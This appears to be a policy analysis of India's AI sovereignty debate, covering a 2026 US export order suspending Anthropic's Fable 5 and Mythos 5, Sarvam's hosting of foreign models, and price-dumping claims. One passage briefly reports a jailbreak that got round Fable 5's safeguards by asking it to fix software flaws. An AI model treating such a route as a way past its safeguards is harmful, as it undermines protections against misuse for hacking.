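On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards against use in hacking, was available only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had no way to block only foreigners,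 so it shut off both models for all customers but kept its other models running.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding.

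Indian developers and companies that used Fable 5 lost access to it overnight. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes India as Anthropic's second-largest market. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, had announced that it would provide Claude to 50,000 employees. The Next Web reported that the deal was "now in limbo", but TCS could still have used Anthropic's other models. Most companies probably suffered little immediate damage, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June and few can have come to rely on it in three days.

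A few Indian organisations had also just gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model for finding security flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The order named only the two newer models, so these organisations probably kept their access.

### What Indians said about it

The policy expert Prasanto Roy told The Next Web that "American AI models are bound to American geopolitics." Kumar called the ban "a strong reminder of why sovereignty matters" in a post quoted in Teluguz's *Sarvam CEO Pushes for Sovereign AI*. Sarvam was raising money the same week, so it had a good deal to gain from that view.

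People who agreed about the danger wanted different remedies. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the IT company Infosys, proposed a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore a year, plus ₹2 lakh crore (2 trillion rupees) in credit guarantees for cloud computing, hardware and semiconductors. The fund's yearly amount is about 24 times the Mission's planned average annual spending, although The Next Web wrote that the fund would quadruple annual spending. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, an investor in Sarvam, argued that talent and access to computing power matter more than capital.

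Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun planning infrastructure that would be "domestically controlled". The headline's word "indigenous" means something different, because a data centre full of Nvidia chips can be under Indian control without being indigenous.

MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, raised the matter with American officials in Washington two weeks after the order. He was there for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group trying to build AI supply chains without China. He believed they had assured him that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", he told Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*.

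That assurance soon looked weak. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Krishnan's version also covers only access that India already has.

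Mythos 5 did not return to India when Fable 5 did. According to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026), it was available only to the original members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Gupta attributes this to export restrictions that Washington had kept, but Lutnick's letter lifted the controls on both models. The limit may instead have been part of Anthropic's agreement with the government. India was still asking for access in July.

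The next order could be harder on India. In June, Americans lost the models too, which gave the US government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If Anthropic had such controls, the government could cut off India alone while American customers kept their access.

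### Whether an Indian model could have replaced them

No Indian model could have replaced Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for difficult programming and security work. In April, Sarvam's 105B scored less than a third as high as the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index. The Next Web judged that no Indian company was close to matching the withdrawn models. Even the improved 105B from November is only comparable to Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in Sarvam's own tests.

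Sarvam's models were a realistic alternative to Fable 5 for simpler work in Indian languages, such as customer-service calls, but companies doing that work had little need for Fable 5 anyway. According to NVIDIA, the authority that issues Aadhaar identity numbers already uses Sarvam's AI for spoken feedback and fraud alerts.

MeitY found partial substitutes for Mythos in its security testing. Gupta quotes Krishnan as saying that the ministry was testing critical code with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) instead gives 60-70% as the share of the testing that existing models could do. These claims are very different, because a model that is 60% as capable might still miss all of the most dangerous flaws. Gupta's version is probably more reliable because it quotes Krishnan directly. Krishnan did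 not name the models, but they were most likely foreign, since Gupta reports work on Indian frontier models as a separate effort.

Many companies elsewhere turned to Chinese models. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Gupta reported that Indian companies were also considering Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Jaspreet Bindra of the consultancy AI&Beyond warned that the US government might see widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal.

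The June order is therefore a better argument for running open models on Indian servers than for making models in India. A company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have kept working throughout, while one that relied on Indian models would have had to give up its hardest tasks.

### Sarvam's service for foreign models

Sarvam reached much the same conclusion. On 17 November 2026 it opened Token Factory, a service that runs open-weights models on GPUs in India and charges by the token. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Sarvam's 105B, Google's Gemma 4, and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) among those available. All accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so customers can switch models with very little new code.

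On the same day, Raghavan told a conference in Bengaluru that India risked becoming a "digital colony" if it kept renting foreign AI. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)).

Many people online saw a contradiction because Sarvam, the leading example of Indian AI, had built its own models with public support and was now selling access to DeepSeek. It was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day, or about five million a second, on one DeepSeek model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026).

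Kumar answered that the revenue would help pay for building models and that the company had not changed its purpose. He also reportedly promised new Sarvam models within two weeks. Raghavan, his co-founder, said the service ran on separate chips, "entirely funded by private money", and kept Indian users' data in India.

Raghavan's point about money is a fair reply if accurate, and nothing published contradicts it. Sarvam's subsidised access to the Mission's GPUs had ended by March. His point about data is weaker than it sounds, because a customer can also keep data in India by using Claude through Amazon's Indian data centres. A stronger argument would have been that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can take back weights Sarvam has already downloaded, whereas a letter from Washington was enough to remove Fable 5.

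Token Factory therefore gives India more control over foreign models but does not make them indigenous. That control is limited, because Chinese companies could stop publishing new models, and the old ones would be out of date within a year or two. Running a model also does not reveal what its developer trained it to do. *The Sarvam Moment* argues that a country keeps sovereignty over a model's behaviour only if the model is trained on domestic data and operates under local rules. Earlier DeepSeek models tended to repeat Beijing's position on subjects such as Taiwan, so an Indian ministry would want to test what the newer ones write about the disputed border with China before using them to draft a briefing.

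Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with public support should answer for the technology it was expected to develop. But they blame the government more than Sarvam, for supporting chosen companies without building the wider industry those companies need. Sarvam may also have less reason to improve its own models if most of its customers prefer DeepSeek. Daily token counts for the 105B on the same service would help show whether that is happening.

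### Whether any country is fully sovereign

No country is sovereign in AI if sovereignty means owning the full stack. American companies design the leading chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using Dutch machines, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. Chinese companies have trained many of their best models on American chips. Since even the United States and China depend on other countries, the word "sovereign" can seem meaningless.

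These dependencies are very unequal. The Netherlands could slow American chip-making over several years, at great cost to itself, while the US government made two models unavailable worldwide in one evening. India's market size gives it some influence, but it has no comparable power to cut off access.

The need for sovereignty can also depend on the task. Mohapatra told Business Today that banks often need local models, data and hosting, and that defence systems may have to run without an internet connection. A defence ministry could meet that need with a modest model on a few machines it owns, while a software company might reasonably accept the risk of losing Claude for three weeks. The Next Web similarly argues that Indian models do not have to match the frontier immediately, as long as India still has models it can use when the US government changes its policy.

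The columnist T.K. Arun (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic and the Lesson for India*, wants a state-owned AI company for strategic work. He wrote in March, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing some military and surveillance uses of Claude. A state company would be Indian-owned, and the government could keep its models from leaving the country. But the company would still have to buy American chips and compete for the same few engineers.

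An opinion article in ThePrint focuses more on who uses Indian models, arguing that unless companies such as Tata and Reliance build on Sarvam's models at scale, sovereign AI "is not a capability. It is a monument." Adoption matters to sovereignty in practice, because a company cannot quickly switch to an Indian model that its staff have never tested.

Others would rather negotiate secure access to American models than try to replace them. Nikhil Narendran of the law firm Trilegal told Gupta that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment", or at least published rules on who qualifies, based on Pax Silica and similar agreements. Clear rules would help companies plan, but a later administration could change them. This approach is also hard to reconcile with Vembu's advice and Sarvam's new business, since Pax Silica exists to keep China out of the AI supply chain.

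## Whether cheap foreign AI is price dumping

Free or very cheap foreign AI is not legally dumping, because World Trade Organization anti-dumping rules cover goods, not services. India's law against predatory pricing covers services but applies only to sellers that are already dominant, and three foreign companies were giving AI away in India at the same time. The economic complaint is stronger, because an Indian chat assistant has little chance against free ones from OpenAI and Google, and those companies also collect Indian users' conversations. But subscription prices had not risen above their old level by early December 2026, and the Indian government had announced no trade or competition measure against the free offers.

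### The charge and who made it

Rishi Bal, BharatGen's chief executive, told Business Today at the New Delhi summit that "we're getting a price dumping of AI into India". He argued that if a foreign company spent perhaps a trillion dollars on any other product and then supplied it free, "we would ban those imports" (Padmanabhan, *‘Price dumping of AI into India’*, 17 February 2026).

Bal also argued that Indians give up their data in exchange for free AI. Their conversations with ChatGPT improve it, and they then buy the improved model back, which "sounds a lot like exporting cotton and importing textile", as India did under colonial rule.

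He conceded that the policy question is hard, because cheap AI raises productivity and economic growth now. He wanted the dumping to stop in the long term but did not say how. His most concrete suggestion was for India to offer start-ups good models they can run locally at lower cost.

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, made a similar charge in an interview with Business Today on 20 February. He said that in any other industry, spending billions of dollars on something and then giving it away "would be considered dumping". He emphasized the lack of customers more. A start-up can hardly sell an assistant to consumers who already have the best models for free, so he wanted central and state governments to be "a buyer of first resort".

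Both men would gain from the policies they suggest. BharatGen depends on public money and hopes to earn revenue too. In an earlier interview, Outlook Business' *Indian AI Models Critical for Strategic, Cultural Reasons*, Bal said companies would pay for customised models and support contracts, and he proposed incentives for using sovereign AI. Sarvam competes directly with the foreign companies, and Raghavan said government orders would let firms like his "pay the bills". Domestic producers normally start anti-dumping cases too, so the men's interest in the outcome is no reason to dismiss their argument.

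One of Raghavan's figures complicates his case. He said Sarvam had spent about $25–30 million on its models. The Mission's bill for Sarvam's GPUs was ₹246.71 crore, about $27 million at the time, and the government paid at least 40% of it. If Raghavan's figure included that bill, Sarvam also paid much less for its models than they cost to make.

Neither man set out the whole argument, but together their remarks amount to this:

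1. Foreign companies supply AI in India for less than it costs them.
2. Indian developers cannot match those prices, so they fail to win the users they need to grow.
3. Indian users' data makes the foreign products better.
4. India comes to depend on foreign suppliers, who can then raise their prices.
5. The Indian state should therefore act.

### The free offers of 2025 and 2026

| Offer | List price | Free terms | What followed |
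|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go, from OpenAI | ₹399 a month | One year, for users who signed up in a promotion that began on 4 November 2025 | Renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels |
| Google AI Pro, through the phone company Jio | About ₹1,950 a month | 18 months, from October 2025, with a 5G plan of ₹349 or more | Closed to new users by mid-November 2026; existing users keep their 18 months |
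| Perplexity Pro, through the phone company Airtel | ₹17,000 a year | One year, from July 2025 | Closed to new users by early February 2026; existing users keep their year |

OpenAI had launched Go in India only three months before making it free. The plan had cost ₹399 a month, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) gives that as the yearly price. Users had to provide card details and accept automatic payment, so anyone who forgets to cancel starts paying after twelve months, as Deccan Herald (2025) warned on the day the offer opened.

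Jio's customers did not have to pay Google, but they had to keep buying one of Jio's more expensive plans. Chouhan (2026) reports in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* that Jio has replaced the offer with a subscription to Canva, a design program. Rahul M (2026) reports in *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000* that Airtel replaced Perplexity with Adobe Express, another design program. The phone companies seem to have treated AI as one of several perks that help sell phone plans.

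In January 2026, during the free year, Perplexity began asking for a payment card under new billing rules. Many customers had understood Airtel's promise as a year with no conditions, and *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes them as confused and angry.

The advertised value of these gifts is a poor measure of what they cost. Airtel had 360 million customers. If all of them had claimed a subscription advertised at ₹17,000, Perplexity would have given away about $67 billion of service, more than three times the company's valuation in late 2025.

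### What one more user costs

OpenAI does not publish its cost per Indian user, but Sarvam's prices allow a rough estimate. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day, and each exchange takes 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. That makes 300,000 input tokens and 150,000 output tokens a month. At Sarvam's November 2026 prices for its 105B model, ₹10 and ₹25 per million tokens, this user would cost:

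0.3 × ₹10 + 0.15 × ₹25 = ₹6.75 a month

OpenAI's models may cost several times as much to run, and a user who generates images or uploads long files costs far more. Still, serving one more ordinary user costs little compared with ₹399.

Training costs the same however many people use the model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion (about ₹9,300 crore) on training a model that lasts one year and has 500 million users, of whom 5% pay. Shared among all the users, training adds ₹15.50 a month for each. Shared among only the 25 million who pay, it adds ₹310. These are round numbers for illustration, but they show how much depends on the method of accounting:

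| Monthly price | Running cost only (₹7) | With training shared by all users (₹22) | With training shared by paying users (₹317) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Below cost | Below cost | Below cost |
| ₹99, a discount for some users who cancel | Above | Above | Below cost |
| ₹399 | Above | Above | Above |

(In the last column, a free user bears none of the training cost and so costs ₹7.)

The free year was below cost on any measure, but the ordinary price of ₹399 probably was not. The loss on an ordinary free user may have been only a few rupees a month, rather than a share of the billions that Bal and Raghavan mention. No accounting rule determines how much of a model's training cost to assign to each user.

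Advertising can cover a running cost of ₹7 a month for an ordinary free user. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would show labelled advertisements to adults on the Free and Go plans in India, starting with more than 50 brands, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India*. If the advertisements bring in more than ₹7 a month from such a user, OpenAI is no longer serving that person below running cost, and the free service is no more a case of dumping than a free television channel funded by advertising.

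### Whether free AI holds Indian developers back

Raghavan is probably right about consumers. Few people will pay for an Indian assistant, or even try one, when a stronger foreign one is free. A developer without users also doesn't learn where its model fails, and Raghavan warned that Indian models would then improve too slowly to compete.

The free offers were consumer subscriptions. A business, such as a bank that wants software to answer 100,000 calls a day, has to pay for a commercial service. Sarvam is often the cheaper supplier in that market, and it says it undercuts even Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A company that still chooses Google has a reason other than a lower price, perhaps that it wants better answers or already uses Google.

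Quality is therefore an alternative explanation for the weak position of Indian models, and so is a lack of capital. NLIU CBCL's *AI's Market Dominance*, an article from an Indian law school, puts one year's investment in AI start-ups at $92 million in India and $13 billion in the United States. Cheap foreign AI may be part of the reason for the low investment in India, since investors avoid markets where the leading product is free. But a year of free offers did not stop investors from backing Sarvam, the best-known Indian developer, which raised $150 million from HCLTech alone in June 2026.

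Some Indian companies also gain from low prices. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on a foreign model competes with other tutoring apps, not with OpenAI, and cheaper AI lets it serve more students. Bal's concession about productivity applies to these companies, and many more Indian companies use models than train them.

### What the users' data is worth

The claim about data is well founded for consumer services. OpenAI may train on conversations from its free and personal plans unless the user turns that setting off, and few people change such settings. Vengattil (2025), in *OpenAI & Google vie for Indian users with freebies*, writes that the free offers are widely seen as a way to gather training data in many languages. Indians mix languages and write Hindi in Latin letters, and developers cannot easily find examples of this in books.

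The comparison with cotton is less exact. When a mill buys a bale of cotton, no one else can use it, but a question typed into ChatGPT does not reduce BharatGen's stock of text. Indian developers lose out because they never see the question. They have had to collect text in slower ways, and Bal described BharatGen working with publishers and local radio stations. Those sources do not show what farmers ask an AI assistant.

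Bal also worried about start-ups exporting valuable data, but the risk is smaller for them because OpenAI does not, by default, train on data that businesses send through its paid programming interface. A start-up that uses it still sends its customers' data abroad, which raises questions of privacy and control, but that data does not normally improve OpenAI's next model.

### Whether prices rise once users depend on the product

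There is only a month of evidence on ChatGPT Go, because the first free years ended on 4 November 2026 (Business Today, *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*, 2026). So far the evidence is against Bal and Raghavan. The renewal price is ₹399, the same as OpenAI charged in August 2025. Some users who try to cancel are offered three months at ₹99 a month, according to Kanchwala in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*. Users reportedly get the discount by giving price as their reason for leaving and Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI has not explained the discount, but it would not need to offer one if its customers were locked in.

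However, the advertisements are a hidden price increase. Go subscribers pay the same ₹399 but now get advertisements, as do those still in their free year. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* connects the change to OpenAI's plan to go public, which would increase pressure on it to earn money from free users.

A company can recover the cost of a free year without raising its price. If serving a user costs ₹6.75 a month, the free year costs the company ₹81 per user. A user who then pays ₹399 a month for a year brings in about ₹4,700 more than it costs to serve them that year, so the offer breaks even if fewer than 2% of users stay for one paid year. If running costs are ten times higher, about 20% have to stay. At ₹200 a month, practically all of them would have to. The offer is ordinary marketing at the lowest of these costs, but at the highest it is hard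 to justify unless the company later raises prices, carries more advertising or places a high value on data.

Many Indians will not pay even the current price of ChatGPT Go. Vengattil reports that Indians use an average of 21 gigabytes of mobile data a month at 9.2 cents per gigabyte, or about $1.93. ChatGPT Go costs more than twice that.

The best Indian precedent comes from mobile phones. Jio, now Google's partner, entered the market in September 2016 with free calls and data, when three older companies held almost three-quarters of the market. Bhatia and Palepu, in *Reliance Jio*, judged that its pricing might not be predatory "even if its behaviour certainly is". Several rivals later merged or closed, Jio became the largest operator, and the surviving companies raised their prices in 2019, 2021 and 2024. Jio's free offer reduced the number of suppliers, as Bal would expect, but Indian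 mobile data still costs less than in almost any other country, and customers pay far less for it than they did before Jio arrived.

AI companies would find it harder to raise prices than phone companies did. A new phone operator needs radio spectrum and thousands of towers, while a new AI company can download an open-weights model and rent GPUs. Users who depend on foreign AI could still be cut off suddenly, as the US order of June 2026 showed, but that danger is the same whether the service is free or costs ₹1,950 a month.

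### The test in trade law

Under the WTO's *GATT 1994 Article VI*, usually called the Anti-Dumping Agreement, a company dumps a product when its export price is lower than the comparable price in its home market. The full cost of production matters mainly when there is no reliable home price. USTR, the US government's trade office, therefore lists a price below the cost of production, or below the price in other export markets, as an alternative sign of dumping.

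Each offer gives a different result on this test:

- **The free version of ChatGPT** is also free in the United States, so the home and export prices are equal. Bal's main example is therefore not dumping unless investigators set the home price aside as being below cost.
- **ChatGPT Go** has cost $8 a month in the United States since January 2026. Even the full Indian price of ₹399 is only a little over half of that, and the free year was further below it. This is the strongest case of the four.
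- **Google AI Pro** has a list price in India close to its American price of $19.99. Jio's customers got it free, but the export price would be whatever Jio paid Google, which neither company has published.
- **Perplexity Pro** raises the same difficulty, because Airtel stood between Perplexity and the user.

Charging less in a poorer country is also normal business. OpenAI would sell very few subscriptions in India at ₹740 a month, and it still makes money on each extra one it sells at ₹399. For goods, trade law nevertheless counts such a price difference as dumping, whatever the seller's motive, so the legal definition is in one way broader than Bal's.

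Beyond price, the WTO requires an investigation to find that the imports are causing material injury to the domestic industry that makes the like product. Injury can include the threat of harm or a serious delay in establishing a new industry, and such a delay fits Bal's argument well. The government would have to prove that low prices caused the delay, rather than weaker models or a shortage of capital.

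Anti-dumping law does not apply to ChatGPT in practice, because ChatGPT is a service. The WTO's separate agreement on services has no anti-dumping rules, and India's own statute allows anti-dumping duties only on imported articles. The remedy would also suit AI badly. Anti-dumping law does not permit the import ban Bal spoke of, only an extra duty no larger than the gap between the home and export prices. Customs officers usually charge this duty as a percentage of the import price, so a free product would incur none.

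### The test in competition law

India's Competition Act covers services as well as goods, so Raghavan's complaint has a better chance there. Section 4 forbids a dominant company from charging predatory prices, which the Act defines as prices set below cost to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. A complaint has to establish the company's dominance, costs and purpose.

The Competition Commission of India normally measures cost as average variable cost, which excludes fixed expenses such as training. On the estimate above, that is about ₹7 a month for an ordinary user. The ₹399 subscription easily passes the test of whether the price covers this cost, and the ₹99 discounted price probably does too. The free year fails unless the Commission counts advertising revenue or treats the offer as a short promotion. Trade investigators would include a share of fixed costs in the cost of production,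 so a price that is lawful under competition law could still count as dumping under trade law.

Proving dominance is the greater obstacle, because OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were competing for the same Indian users. OpenAI's reported cancellation survey suggests that the company regards Gemini as a serious rival. Bal complained about foreign companies as a group, but Indian law does not recognise collective dominance by separate companies, so the Commission would have to show that one of them could act largely without regard to the others.

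Two earlier decisions show how much turns on this. In 2011 the Commission fined the National Stock Exchange ₹55.5 crore for charging no fees on currency trading, having found that it was dominant and could afford to keep a smaller exchange out of the market. In 2017 it dismissed Airtel's complaint about Jio's free services, because Jio had less than 7% of the market. It accepted that a newcomer may use attractive offers to win customers. (Eight years later Airtel was giving away Perplexity.)

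The Commission published a study of AI in October 2025, and accounts of it differ. CyberPeace's *The Hidden Cost of Free AI* presents it as a warning that free or heavily subsidised AI could distort competition. *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025), by the law firm ELP, lists predatory pricing among the things a dominant company might do with algorithms. That is a different problem, because a shopping site could use AI to set predatory prices for shoes without anyone selling AI too cheaply. CyberPeace has probably read more into the study than it contains.

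Even the NLIU CBCL article calling for the Commission to open its own investigation into OpenAI does not base its case on low prices. It starts from the news agency ANI's lawsuit over OpenAI's use of ANI's reports, and argues that OpenAI may be abusing its control of training data and of the interfaces that other companies build on.

### Open weights, Chinese prices and Sarvam's own free service

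Open-weights models are the hardest case for Bal and Raghavan. DeepSeek spends a lot of money on a model and lets anyone in the world download it free, which is what Raghavan described as dumping. But the model is free in China too, so there is no difference between the home and export price that would count as dumping under trade law. Indian companies can also run the model themselves and keep their users' data. Sarvam does this through Token Factory, so it now sells the kind of model that would count as dumped under Raghavan's description.

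Sarvam also publishes its weights for free, so by Raghavan's definition India is dumping AI on the United States. An American start-up can download the 105B model without paying, though it cost millions of dollars and Indian taxpayers paid part of that.

Chinese companies compete on paid services too. *China's AI price war is exposing India's biggest weakness* (Das, 2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage Jefferies that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs about a quarter as much per token as Anthropic's leading models while coming close to them in performance. This shows only that Z.ai is cheaper than an expensive competitor. To establish dumping, its price abroad would have to be compared with its price in China, and to establish predatory pricing, with its running costs. Because GLM-5.2 has open weights, other companies can also offer it, and they would soon stop if the going price did not cover their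 electricity and chips.

Low prices attract customers quickly. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 21.37 trillion tokens in the week to 21 June 2026, compared with 5.76 trillion for the leading American models. Part of that gap may not be due to price, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable all that week.

Sarvam has given away its service as well as its weights. In April 2026, six weeks after Raghavan's interview, Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam was charging nothing for API access to its 30B and 105B models. This was sensible, because a new supplier needs developers to try its product, but OpenAI could give the same reason for its free year of Go. For a smaller Indian developer such as Soket, a free model from Sarvam is as hard to compete with as one from OpenAI.

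The subsidised GPUs behind Indian models fall under trade law's rules on subsidies, which are separate from those on dumping. If a government helps selected companies and their exports harm producers in another country, that country may charge a countervailing duty to offset the subsidy. The Mission gave this kind of targeted help when it chose twelve teams and paid for much of their computing. But both sets of rules cover only goods, so Indian AI companies such as Sarvam face no such duty, and India has no remedy against OpenAI.

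Given these cases, Bal and Raghavan can reasonably make only a narrower argument, that a few very rich foreign companies can afford to lose money for longer than any Indian one and that India has an interest in who wins. That argument is about size and nationality, so it would still be true if ChatGPT had cost ₹399 from the first day.

### What the government could do

**Import limits** would be the most drastic response. India can block foreign services, as it did with TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, but the law it used concerns security and public order, not prices. India has not limited any AI imports on the grounds of price. Blocking ChatGPT would immediately end the productivity gains that Bal acknowledges, and would push many users towards Chinese open models, which the government cannot keep out.

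**Duties** would need a new law and would probably have to be a fixed charge per user, since a percentage duty on a free service would raise no money. WTO members also agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and repeatedly renewed that promise through 2024, although India often objected. India's closest equivalent was a 6% levy on online advertising bought from foreign companies. It would probably have applied to ChatGPT's new advertisements, but the government abolished it in April 2025 after years of American complaints and has not replaced it with a duty on foreign AI.

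Competition cases are possible under existing law but would probably fail to prove dominance. In 2024 the government drafted a Digital Competition Bill that would have placed duties on large digital companies without waiting for proof of harm, but it later withdrew the draft. In *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India*, Nayyar (2026) wants to revive it to deal with large technology companies' power over the AI supply chain. Carnegie India (2025) argues that many practices covered by the draft can also benefit competition, so regulators should judge them case by case. Google and Amazon helped fund that paper, but its point applies well to free trials, which can help a newcomer as easily as they protect a dominant company.

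Neither the bill nor a case seems likely soon. The law firm AZB & Partners concluded after the February summit that antitrust action on AI "does not appear to be an immediate priority". CyberPeace proposes a milder rule requiring companies to be open about the terms of free access. Companies could have to tell customers before they sign up when free access ends, what renewal costs and how their data will be used. Perplexity's users would then not have been surprised in January. The rule would cost almost nothing, but it would not bring Sarvam any customers.

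**Government purchasing** deals more directly with the problem Raghavan describes. It would give Indian developers income and users without making AI more expensive for anyone else. India has also not joined the WTO agreement that opens government contracts to foreign suppliers. But officials and the public might have to use a worse product. In November 2026 the government was still considering whether to ask critical sectors such as defence to prefer Indian models, and had not adopted a general rule making it the first buyer.

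**Subsidies for users** would fund a free Indian assistant to compete with free foreign ones. At ₹6.75 per person a month, serving 100 million people would cost ₹810 crore a year, about four-fifths of the Mission's 2026–27 budget, and many of them might still prefer ChatGPT. Bal's proposed incentives for companies that use sovereign AI would cost less and could go to firms that have a use for Indian languages. The Mission's existing 40% discount only partly does this, because it lowers the price of GPU time rather than of Indian models. A start-up could apparently use the discounted GPU time to run DeepSeek.

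Bernstein, another brokerage that Das cites, recommends that Indian companies build specialised models rather than compete with free general-purpose assistants. These models would serve fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and finance, and would be built on data that foreign companies do not have. A hospital group that needs such a model cannot get it from a free ChatGPT subscription, so the model's developer could charge enough to cover the cost.

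## The case for and against paying for national models

The best reasons for India to fund its own models are to serve languages that foreign companies neglect and to train people who can build models. Catching up with the strongest American models is a much weaker reason, because the Mission's budget is far too small. Sarvam says its voice services already reach millions of Indians, but foreign assistants have hundreds of millions of users in India. Investors put more than $300 million into Sarvam in 2026, even though it gives away its main models and charges for services and hosting.

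### What public money could buy

Foreign developers have the least reason to serve India's smaller languages. Bodo has about 1.5 million speakers, and few of them would pay for a subscription, so a company gains little by collecting Bodo text. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, made a broader argument at a Bengaluru conference in November, saying that most AI is "English first", while almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, Business Standard reported.

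The case for public funding is getting weaker for the larger languages. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026), which covers a study by the data company Tracxn, reports that Google's Gemini natively supports nine Indian languages and that OpenAI has built a test covering 12. India's constitution lists 22, so the case is strongest for the other ten or so. Dhruvaraj's *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026) reports that Sarvam describes its platform as spanning all 22, but the documentation for Sarvam's 105B model lists support for only ten. BharatGen's Param2 covers all 22, though BharatGen has not published scores showing how well.

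Public money can also train people. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys, estimates that only 25,000 people worldwide can create frontier models, according to Motilal Oswal's *India needs homegrown AI foundational models, says Vishal Sikka* (2026). Companies tend to spend too little on this training because rivals can hire the engineers afterwards, which is a standard argument for government funding. The benefit to India depends on those engineers staying, or at least publishing what they learned. Sarvam plans to open an office in San Francisco to find AI talent.

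A third argument for national models is that they would give India bargaining power. Palit and Kaur (2026), in *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, describe language models as strategic assets and argue that building them would help India become a provider of AI as well as a consumer. A country with a usable model of its own can also refuse bad terms from a foreign supplier, even if it never uses that model. But the model has to be good enough to replace the foreign one, and no Indian model could have replaced the two that the US government withdrew in June 2026.

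*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, part of the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, Economic Survey 2025-26, points out that users of a closed model cannot know what its developer has changed. This is a concern for public services, since a welfare office's assistant might answer the same question differently in March than it did in February. With open weights, the office can keep the version it tested. A foreign open model solves this problem as well as an Indian one does, so the argument supports hosting models in India more than training them there.

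### The objections and the replies

Opponents of national models argue that competing with the leading developers costs too much. The best known is Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar. "Foundation models are not the best use of your money," he told reporters in December 2024, according to Business Today (2024). The Economic Survey 2025-26 also says that closing the gap with those developers would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs", and recommends smaller systems for particular sectors instead. The finance ministry published the survey days before a budget that gave the Mission half of what MeitY had asked for.

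Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut in November 2026, according to Business Standard. That is more than 70 times the Mission's five-year budget.

Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya argue in *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, a reply to Nilekani in Outlook Business, that clever design now matters more than size. Sarvam's costs partly support this, since pre-training its 30B and 105B models probably cost only about ₹12.5 crore at the rate it paid for GPUs. So a useful model can be cheap, although matching frontier models is still expensive.

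Several of their examples support Nilekani's case more than their own. Pruning removes parts of a finished model, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Q-LoRA, a low-memory form of fine-tuning, compresses a finished model and trains only a small set of extra numbers. All three start from a model that somebody has already paid to train, which strengthens the case for adapting a foreign one.

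**Free open models already exist.** Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, told Singh that his firm mostly fine-tunes and runs existing models, because training one from scratch is impractical for many start-ups.

The best reply is that an adapted model inherits the original model's tokenizer, which fine-tuning does not change. A model adapted from Meta's Llama would stay slow and expensive to run in Malayalam unless the developer replaced the tokenizer and retrained much of the model. This reply is much weaker for Hindi, because some foreign tokenizers handle it nearly as well as Indian ones do.

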